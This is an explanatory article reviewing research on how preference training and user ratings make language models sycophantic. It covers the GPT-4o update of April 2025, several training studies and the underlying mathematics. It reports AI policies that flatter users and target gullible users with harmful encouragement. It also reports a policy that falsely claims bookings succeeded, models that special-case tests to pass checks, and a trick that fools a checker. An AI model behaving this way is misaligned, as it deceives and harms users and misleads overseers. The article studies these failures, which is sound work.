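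Few real people would reward such advice in a therapy conversation, so the team then had only some of the simulated users reward it. Background descriptions presented these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to give it to them while behaving well with everyone else. It also learned to do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

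The ideal solution from earlier explains why such a small group can matter. Suppose encouragement has a reward tilt of +2 among the 2% and −2 among the others. If the prompt reveals which group a user belongs to, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of encouragement by 7.4 for the first group and divides them by 7.4 for the second, regardless of the groups' sizes. If the prompt reveals nothing about the user, the average tilt is −1.92, and encouragement becomes rarer for everybody. Real training also needs enough examples from the small group, and in this experiment 2% was enough.

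This policy scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In a separate experiment, the team had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. But they designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how many real users would do the same. In one setting, which they call unrealistic, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

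### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on real users' ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

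OpenAI believes such changes weakened the main reward's ability to limit sycophancy, and a calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how that could happen. When training adds several rewards together, the combined tilt is the weighted sum of their tilts. Suppose the main reward has a tilt of −0.5 towards agreeing with mistaken users, and the user ratings have a tilt of +1.5. If the ratings have 20% of the total weight, the combined tilt is −0.1, and training still discourages agreement. At 30%, it is +0.1, and training encourages agreement.

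None of OpenAI's tests for approving a release measured sycophancy specifically, and the new model generally did well on tests with fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and judged it by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win clicks through flattery would do well on these measures, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

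By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began a full withdrawal, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's accounts show that an update trained partly on user ratings was noticeably more sycophantic and that the company's checks failed to stop it, but not how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the cause either. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI first described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of its training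 and later described the reward as additional. OpenAI also said that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

The episode is therefore consistent with the earlier simulations but does not confirm their more extreme results. OpenAI's accounts contain no sign that the model singled out a small group of users.

### What flattering advice does to the people who rate it

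The GPT-4o case leaves open whether ordinary users give better ratings to advice that flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with 2,405 people in the United States. They studied advice about personal conflicts, where a model can flatter users by endorsing their actions without agreeing to any false claim.

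In the first test, 11 models responded to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted against the writer of every post selected, but the models still endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

In two experiments, participants then imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

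| | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | about 62% higher | about 43% higher | about 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | about 28% lower | about 21% lower | about 10% lower |

The figures compare people who received sycophantic advice with people who received non-sycophantic advice. These effects did not differ significantly between warm and neutral replies, or when participants were told that a human had written the reply.

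Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, which covers the first and third experiments, Cheng and colleagues reported that in both experiments, average ratings of answer quality were about 9% higher for sycophantic advice. Each participant judged only one kind of advice, so these ratings resemble thumbs-up clicks more than comparisons between two answers. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward advice that left people less willing to apologise.

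The premium was no larger when people discussed their own conflicts, which doesn't support the idea that people are especially biased when they rate responses to their own prompts. This is a weak test, though, because participants in the other experiment were imagining the conflict as their own.

The study measured people's intentions, not whether they later apologised. It did not include a group that received no advice, so the non-sycophantic replies may have caused part of the difference by making people more self-critical. Nobody had independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the endorsement in the live chats may have been deserved.

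Even so, the experiments show that ordinary people rate flattering advice more highly even when it may harm their judgement, whereas the simulations had to assume this. They don't show that the preference is strong enough to shape a model, since Cheng and colleagues didn't train one on the ratings. The preference is modest, like the raters' biases in the comparison datasets, but optimisation can amplify a modest preference.

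### Does the model need to represent the rater's mistake?

Lang and colleagues showed in simulations that a model can benefit from a rater's mistake without representing it as a mistake. They found the best policy with a standard procedure that calculates the value of each action from the learned rewards. Nothing in the resulting policy represented a rater or a rater's beliefs, but it still hid errors because hiding them had the higher reward.

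The same explanation is enough to explain the persuasive answers in the study by Wen and colleagues. The policy tried different ways of arguing, and PPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Wen and colleagues also checked for internal signs of deception with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. A similar probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but this one did little better than chance. The policy may not have distinguished its wrong programs from its correct ones, or the probe may have measured the wrong signal.

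The policy trained by Williams and colleagues had to represent more, since it treated users differently according to their descriptions. But an association between signs of dependence and encouraging replies would have been enough to produce that difference. When the team asked a policy trained with 10% vulnerable users to reason before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. The policy hadn't been trained on written reasoning of this kind, and Williams and colleagues warn that the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answers. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o don't discuss the model's internal representations.

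A policy that represented the raters' beliefs could exploit a new gap in what raters can see as soon as it learned of the gap, whereas one that had only learned which actions earn reward would need further training first. None of these experiments tested for that difference.

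## How much comes from earlier training data?

A model may be sycophantic before it receives any feedback, because web text and example answers could teach it to go along with the user. Preference training is any stage that optimises a model against comparisons or ratings. To measure how much sycophancy it adds, researchers have to test the same model before and after that stage.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to answer this question. Each item in its test opens with a short biography in which a user states a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and then asks for the model's opinion. In one item, a researcher called Mark rejects the claim that work on interpreting neural networks is on the wrong track, and asks whether the model agrees with the claim. A sycophantic model rejects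 it because Mark does. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the 2022 study, large pretrained models already tended to take the user's side, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency.

Later tests gave conflicting results. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger pretrained PaLM models, and instruction tuning increased it. But when the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated part of the 2022 test on OpenAI's models, the pretrained ones showed little or no sycophancy. Only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

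### Three open pipelines, stage by stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the common explanation on three model families whose developers had released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each training stage: OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). All three went through pretraining, SFT and preference training, which used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and a close relative of DPO for SmolLM3. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then had a round of RLVR.

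The team ran three benchmarks at every checkpoint. SycEval combines maths and medical questions with challenges that push for a specific wrong answer. The challenges range from a flat contradiction to an invented citation, and the score is the share that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The opinion test from 2022 measures how often the model sides with the user, so an even-handed model would score 50%. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as validating users' feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting doubtful premises.

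| Test and model (scores in %) | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final model | Change during preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | −5.4 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +3.3 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | −5.8 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +2.2 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +7.2 |
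| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | +4.0 |

Scores hardly changed in the two comparisons missing from the table. In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four (by 4.2 points on average), lowered it in four (by 3.6) and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about +0.3 points.

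The 92% figure overstates the role of SFT in the opinion test, where the neutral score is 50%. If we count only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3 after SFT was 83% as sycophantic as it was after DPO, and DPO accounted for more than a third of the rise since pretraining. In OLMo 3, more than half of the rise in opinion sycophancy came during RLVR, after preference training had finished. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace the source of that rise in the data, because the developers released the prompts and rewards for that stage but not the model's answers.

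The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. In all three families, SFT made models give in less often on maths questions but more often on medical ones. For Tülu 3, the rate fell from 54.6% to 27.6% in maths and rose from 61.2% to 79.6% in medicine. DPO then lowered the medical rate to 69.9%. The ELEPHANT average leaves out some of the largest effects of DPO. When OLMo 3 advised people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of answers that avoided direct guidance from 65.8% to 83.9%, but lowered the share that accepted the person's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%.

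### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to identify the data responsible. As a network processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers called activations. The team took 450 of the biography questions and recorded the activations for the sycophantic answer and for the alternative. The average difference between the two gave them a "sycophancy direction". They then scored each training example $x$ by how far it lay in that direction:

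$$s(x) = (\bar{a}(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $\bar{a}(x)$ is the average activation over the example's text, $\mu$ is the average over the sampled training data, and $\hat{v}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. A positive score means the example lies further in the sycophantic direction than the average example.

To check whether the direction affected behaviour, the team added it to the activations while the models answered 20 prompts that invited agreement or praise. An AI judge rated the answers for sycophancy out of 100. The rating rose from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3.

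SFT and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3. Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. But SmolLM3 saw 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, OLMo 3 saw 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 saw 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that most of the exposure to sycophancy probably came during SFT.

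Yang and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive, not causal. A high score shows that a text produces activations like those of a sycophantic answer, but training on that text may not make a model sycophantic. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of arithmetic word problems, including one in which a farmer called Mr Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring datasets often contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track those. Retraining the models without the suspect datasets would directly test whether they cause sycophancy, but the study didn't do this.

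Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because SFT makes each example answer more likely, while DPO acts on the difference between two answers. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher for sycophancy on average than the rejected ones, so by this measure the comparisons did favour it.

Much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had already been through preference training. If a company's raters taught its model to flatter, a small open model could learn the habit from SFT examples the first model wrote. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't measure this influence.

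### How early does it start?

Part of the disagreement about pretrained models comes from counting changed answers. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only when the user's influence exceeds the model's initial confidence. They measure both on the same scale, using the logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by the probability of the suggested one.

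Suppose a pretrained model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the user's wrong suggestion 20%. The log of the ratio between them is $\ln 3.5$, or 1.25. If hearing the suggestion shifts this log ratio by 1.5 in the user's favour, the model switches answers. After further training, the probabilities might be 95% and 2%, which gives a log ratio of 3.86, and the same shift no longer changes the answer. A count of changed answers would show less sycophancy, although the user had as much influence as before.

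Yao and colleagues measured this influence in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected. Every later checkpoint gave in to such objections more often than the pretrained model it came from.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that in most lineages the pretrained model already gave in to pressure. They inserted a verdict on a moral story as if the model had already given it, then had the user dispute it or make a neutral remark. Later training raised or lowered average susceptibility, typically by about 11 percentage points. The two studies used different questions and models, and Huang and Cai supplied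 the initial verdict, so it is still unclear how readily a pretrained model gives up an answer of its own. They also counted a change from a wrong verdict to a right one as giving in, so they measured susceptibility to pressure more than harm to accuracy.

Some of the sycophancy in a pretrained model may come from instruction data rather than ordinary web text. At the end of OLMo 3's first stage of pretraining, pressure from the user made the model 24 percentage points more likely to abandon a verdict. That figure rose to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of the next stage, when the developers introduced data that included instructions and answers. Some of that data came from other models, which makes it harder to separate pretraining from later stages.

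Later training also strongly influences which questions a model yields on. In one story, someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained model, but when the user disputed the model's verdict on the story, the chance of abandoning it rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. For most models that went through SFT, the checkpoint after preference training predicted well which questions the final model would yield on, while the pretrained model hardly predicted this. Preference training can therefore leave average sycophancy almost unchanged while changing which users receive sycophantic answers.

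### Sycophancy from neutral comparisons

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues found that DPO had a much larger effect in the same OLMo 3 model. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, and challenged each answer with 11 messages that named no alternative, such as "Are you sure?" The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time and the DPO model 31.6% of the time.

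The comparisons did not obviously reward giving in to the user. Only 4% of them involved more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues looked instead at which models had written the answers. In about half of the comparisons, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the pushback test, the larger model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%.

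To see why this could matter, suppose that model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers, the log-odds that $C$ wrote $y_1$ and $R$ wrote $y_2$, and not the reverse, are

$$\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = r(y_1) - r(y_2), \qquad r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $r$ as the reward. DPO therefore rewards anything that $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, including habits unrelated to why $C$ is better. Qwen3-32B's odds of giving in are 26 times those of Qwen3-0.6B. If the reward carried over perfectly to conversations with pushback, the ideal solution at $\beta = 0.5$ would multiply the student's odds of giving in by $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.1, raising its rate from 12.5% to 42%. With the labels swapped, the rate would fall to about 3%.

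The experiments partly support this explanation. The team trained 15 DPO models on answers from different pairs of teachers, and the log ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The student trained on the original Qwen pair gave in more than a third of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6%, but also made the student much worse at answering questions in general. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered.

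The most informative comparison used Tülu 3. Its official DPO stage, which compared answers from a varied pool of models, reduced the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and kept the same prompts, but had the two Qwen models write the answers. The rate then rose from 11.4% to 27.0%. Preference training can therefore cause a large rise in sycophancy, depending on where the answers come from.

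The behaviour does not seem to come from a small set of bad examples. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious-looking comparisons did not reduce it, and about 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons were enough to reproduce it.

The teachers' sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, however. Qwen3-14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so preferring its answers should have made the student a little less sycophantic. Instead, the student's rate almost doubled, from 12.5% to 24.5%, and preferring the smaller model's answers cut it to 6.6%. The student may have learned something else that distinguishes larger models from smaller ones. But with two OLMo 2 models, the smaller one was more sycophantic, and preferring its answers produced a rate of 17.9%, against 11.9% for preferring the larger model's. So the teachers' sycophancy and some other effect of their size may both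 matter. The study covered only students of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of factual question.

### Can both accounts be right?

Yang and colleagues found that DPO added 3 points to factual sycophancy in OLMo 3, while Blank and colleagues found that it added 19 points on the same checkpoints. The wording of the challenge probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues always named a wrong answer in the challenge. When Blank and colleagues did the same in a separate test, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%.

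The earlier covariance account predicts little growth in that situation. For a given reward tilt and weak optimisation, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.109 when the model gives in 12.5% of the time and only 0.024 at 97.5%. But this can't fully explain the small rise on SycEval, where the SFT model gave in 60.5% of the time and had plenty of room to get worse. On many questions the model may have given in nearly always or nearly never, which the average would hide, or DPO may have taught it something specific to objections that name no alternative.

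Under the covariance account, preference training need not create sycophancy or even increase it. Optimisation reweights the responses the SFT model already produces, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most prompts. Their theory is therefore compatible with sycophancy that is high after SFT, then rises in some cases and falls in others.

Assigning each stage a fixed share of the sycophancy also makes little sense. The same reward can add much more sycophancy to a model that already agrees with users fairly often than to one that rarely does, and that extra increase requires both the earlier training and the optimisation. Removing sycophancy from the SFT data could therefore reduce how much a biased reward adds, even if SFT alone seemed to contribute little.

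The neutral comparisons are harder to reconcile with the usual explanation of the bias. Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's bias towards agreement to raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers. In the OLMo 3 data, those choices strongly favoured correction when the user was wrong, but the model still became more likely to give in. The covariance formula can describe this result because it applies to any reward, including the one implicit in DPO. But that implicit reward comes from comparing the trained model with the SFT model, so nobody can use it to predict the result before training. Raters' preference for agreement is one source of sycophancy, but preference training can also produce sycophancy when raters don't have that preference.

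### What does this say about commercial systems?

The three open pipelines are a weak test of human feedback, because other models wrote most of the answers being compared, and most labels were either chosen by AI judges or based on which model wrote the answer. Yang and colleagues found that this kind of preference training added little sycophancy on average, but their results don't rule out a larger effect from human raters. The evidence on RLHF itself is limited and mixed. Perez and colleagues found no change in sycophancy, whereas Shapira and colleagues found more in a PPO-trained Llama model than in its SFT version.

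Large commercial systems differ in other ways that could matter. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 learned partly from users' ratings of answers to their own messages, and none of the open models did. DPO on a fixed dataset also can't find new ways to please people, whereas a company that keeps collecting ratings of its latest model can reinforce them as they appear. A larger model might resist pressure better because it is more confident about the facts, or it might be better at predicting what a user wants to hear. Experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters can't show which effect would be stronger.

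A company could measure the effect directly by training two copies of the same SFT checkpoint, one with user ratings and one without, and testing both for sycophancy.

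## How do the network and the update rule shape what is learned?

Two developers could train on the same feedback and end up with different models. In the ideal solution, the final policy depends only on the base policy, the reward and the optimisation strength $\beta$. A real network approaches that solution, if at all, through thousands of small changes to its weights. Each change depends on which answers the policy generated, and because all answers share the same weights, changing the probability of one also affects others.

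### Rewards reach only what the policy writes

PPO and its relatives are policy-gradient methods. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer gets an advantage $A$, which is its reward minus the average reward. Each answer then moves the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The update rule makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. An answer the policy never writes contributes nothing to the update, however well it would have scored. If 1% of a policy's answers show some behaviour, about 15% of 16-answer batches will include it. If only 0.01% do, about one batch in 600 will include it.

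To see how this affects growth, suppose a single number $z$ (a logit) controls how often a behaviour appears, so that its probability is $p = \sigma(z)$. Let $\Delta$ be the average reward of answers with the behaviour minus that of answers without it. The policy's average reward is then a constant plus $p\Delta$. Since the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, gradient ascent raises $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$. Converting the change in $z$ back into a change in $p$ brings in the same factor again:

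$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dz}{dt} = [p(1-p)]^2\,\Delta$$

With the same reward difference, the behaviour spreads about 640 times faster at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.01$. In the ideal solution, the ratio is about 25 because the factor $p(1-p)$ appears only once instead of twice. The table shows how much optimisation a behaviour needs to reach 50% when $\Delta = 1$. The units of training time are arbitrary, and the calculation leaves out the KL penalty.

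| Starting frequency | $\beta$ needed in the ideal solution | Training time needed with policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |

A variant called natural policy gradient would remove the difference. In this example it divides the change in $z$ by $p(1-p)$, so $z$ rises at the steady rate $\Delta$, just as it does in the ideal solution when $\beta$ increases. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a language model. Some common algorithms fall between ordinary and natural policy gradient. GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, usually divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which would reduce the ratio of 640 to about 127. No real network has one logit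 per behaviour, so these figures only illustrate how strongly policy gradient favours what is already common.

### Early leads grow

In the ideal solution, two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. Policy gradient doesn't preserve them, as the research group Geodesic shows with toy models published in 2026. Each answer in these models has its own logit, which changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. If two answers share the highest reward, they have the same advantage $A$, and the ratio between them changes as

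$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)\,A$$

As long as the policy sometimes writes a worse answer, $A$ is positive and the good answer that started out more likely increases its lead over the other. Suppose two good answers start at 6% and 4%, and a bad one at 90%. By the time the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the good ones are at about 91% and 8%, whereas the ideal solution would have left them at 59% and 40%. Policy gradient can therefore reduce variety even when neither the raters nor the reward model prefers one good answer to another.

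Chance can give one good answer its initial lead over another. When Geodesic set the starting probabilities of two good answers equal and trained on small random samples, some runs came to favour one and some the other. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced this spread between runs, because each update was closer to the average update.

An early lead can also outweigh a difference in reward for a while. In another of the toy models, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, while a trick that always fools the checker earns 1. If honest attempts start at 4%, the trick at 2% and failures (worth 0) at 94%, the logit for honest attempts at first rises about 1.6 times as fast as the trick's. Once honest attempts dominate, the average reward is close to 0.8, so they have almost no advantage over it, while the trick still has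 an advantage of about 0.2. With exact gradients and enough training, the trick always comes to dominate. Starting with honest attempts ahead delays this, and a developer who stops training early enough may never see it.

The same mathematics applies to differences that the reward can't detect. Suppose a model has one internal strategy of completing tasks to help the user and another of completing them to score well. If both succeed equally often in training, they earn the same reward on average, and whichever was more common at the start becomes even more common. Geodesic simulated this from different starting mixtures. The runs had identical success rates throughout training but behaved differently in new situations where the two strategies diverged.

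Geodesic says its models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models, but it cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) that found similar dynamics in language models built to contain a mixture of strategies.

### Reasoning that comes with the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The log-probability of the whole output is a sum over its tokens, so the basic method multiplies the update for every token, including those in the reasoning, by the same advantage. When the output succeeds, reasoning that did not contribute to the success becomes more likely along with reasoning that did.

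*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested how much this can matter. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with several tests, one of them wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by adding a special case for it. When the system prompt encouraged special cases, GPT-4o-mini added one 28% of the time. The researchers then sampled up to ten solutions per problem, kept only those without a special case and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned the same model on these examples with the encouraging prompt removed.

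Every final answer in the training data was honest, yet the trained model special-cased its code more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. The reasoning before the honest code is probably why. It included references to the tests in half of the examples, a plan to pass them in 32%, and an observation that one was wrong in 20%. Special-casing became less common when the team left the encouraging prompt in place during training.

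The same data also made GPT-4o special-case its code more often. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already special-cased frequently, it reduced the behaviour, but by less than the same training with the prompt left in. So the data's effect did not depend entirely on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. The balance between learning from honest answers and learning from suspicious reasoning seems to depend on what the model already does.

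The training was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and the mismatch between the two prompts made such reasoning unusually common in the data. Azarbal and colleagues say this procedure is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests. They didn't train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct check of their explanation.

Written reasoning also differs from the computation inside the network. In the discussion of the experiment, one reader objected that an update favours whatever weight change most easily makes the same tokens more likely. That change may not reinforce the computation that first produced them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training reinforces the text of the reasoning than that it reinforces the motives behind an answer.

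### An accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. But a policy-gradient update depends on how much rewards differ among the answers the policy writes. Suppose a policy writes three kinds of answer, and the reward model scores the best 0.51, the middle one 0.50 and the worst 0.49. The reward model's accuracy is perfect, but no advantage exceeds 0.02, so the policy learns slowly.

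Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of the reward across the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of that variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. In a simplified setting where every answer has its own logit, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks nearly every pair can be fast, provided it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

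To test this, the team used a large public reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They also built a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but compressed the differences between scores. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against each of them, with all rewards on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
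|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model fitted to answers from a public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the reward models imitating the true reward worked better than the true reward. Over longer runs, the gains from the imitations levelled off sooner and could reverse, as overoptimisation would predict. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with a combination of variance and accuracy at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be slow, so they illustrate the effect but can't show how often it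 matters in practice.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that mainly separates elegant proofs from clumsy ones gives little guidance to a policy that can't yet write a proof. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models against four public reward models, the best reward model differed between policies. The update rule is responsible for this, because under best-of-$N$ selection, which uses only the ranking of outputs, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

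### When DPO makes the preferred answer rarer

DPO compares answers that are already in the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate any during training. But its loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied where the lost probability goes. In its simplest experiments, each model trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

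The cause is how the network represents text. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, and has another list, $W_z$, for each possible next token $z$. The token's logit is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. To widen the gap between the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$. This also raises the logit of every other token whose list has a positive inner product with that direction.

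Suppose the lists contain just one number, running from denial to affirmation, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The value for "No" minus the value for "Never" is +1, so the update pushes $h$ towards affirmation. If the probabilities start at 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", raising $h$ by 2 changes them to about 24%, 0.4% and 76%. "No" has become much more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

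For longer answers, the team derived a score that predicts the problem from the network's internal representations. If $s^+$ is the sum of the lists $h$ over the chosen answer and $s^-$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$s^+ \cdot s^- - \lVert s^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means that the network represents the two answers similarly. When the team grouped comparisons by this score and trained on each group separately, the groups with higher scores always produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen answers. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict the falls. Because the score depends on the network's representations, a comparison that is harmless for one model can be damaging for another.

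The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so many pairs only ranked one refusal above another. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

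The theory treats the lists $h$ as if training could change each one independently, but in real networks it can't. DPO also generally improves models on ordinary tasks, so much of the displaced probability probably goes to answers about as good as the chosen one. The finding still helps explain the earlier result that DPO can move probability onto answers nobody has compared. The geometry the network learned before DPO began partly determines which answers gain probability.

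### The reward model has a starting point too

A reward model also begins as a language model, and training on comparisons may leave some of its earlier leanings in place. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten public reward models to score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models based on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while those based on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". An earlier study had found that one developer's Gemma-based model favoured "Love" and its Llama-based model favoured "Freedom", although both were trained on the same comparisons.

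The team found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before and after instruction tuning. They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same 77,000 comparisons and the same settings. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed for about a third of the run, and then barely changed.

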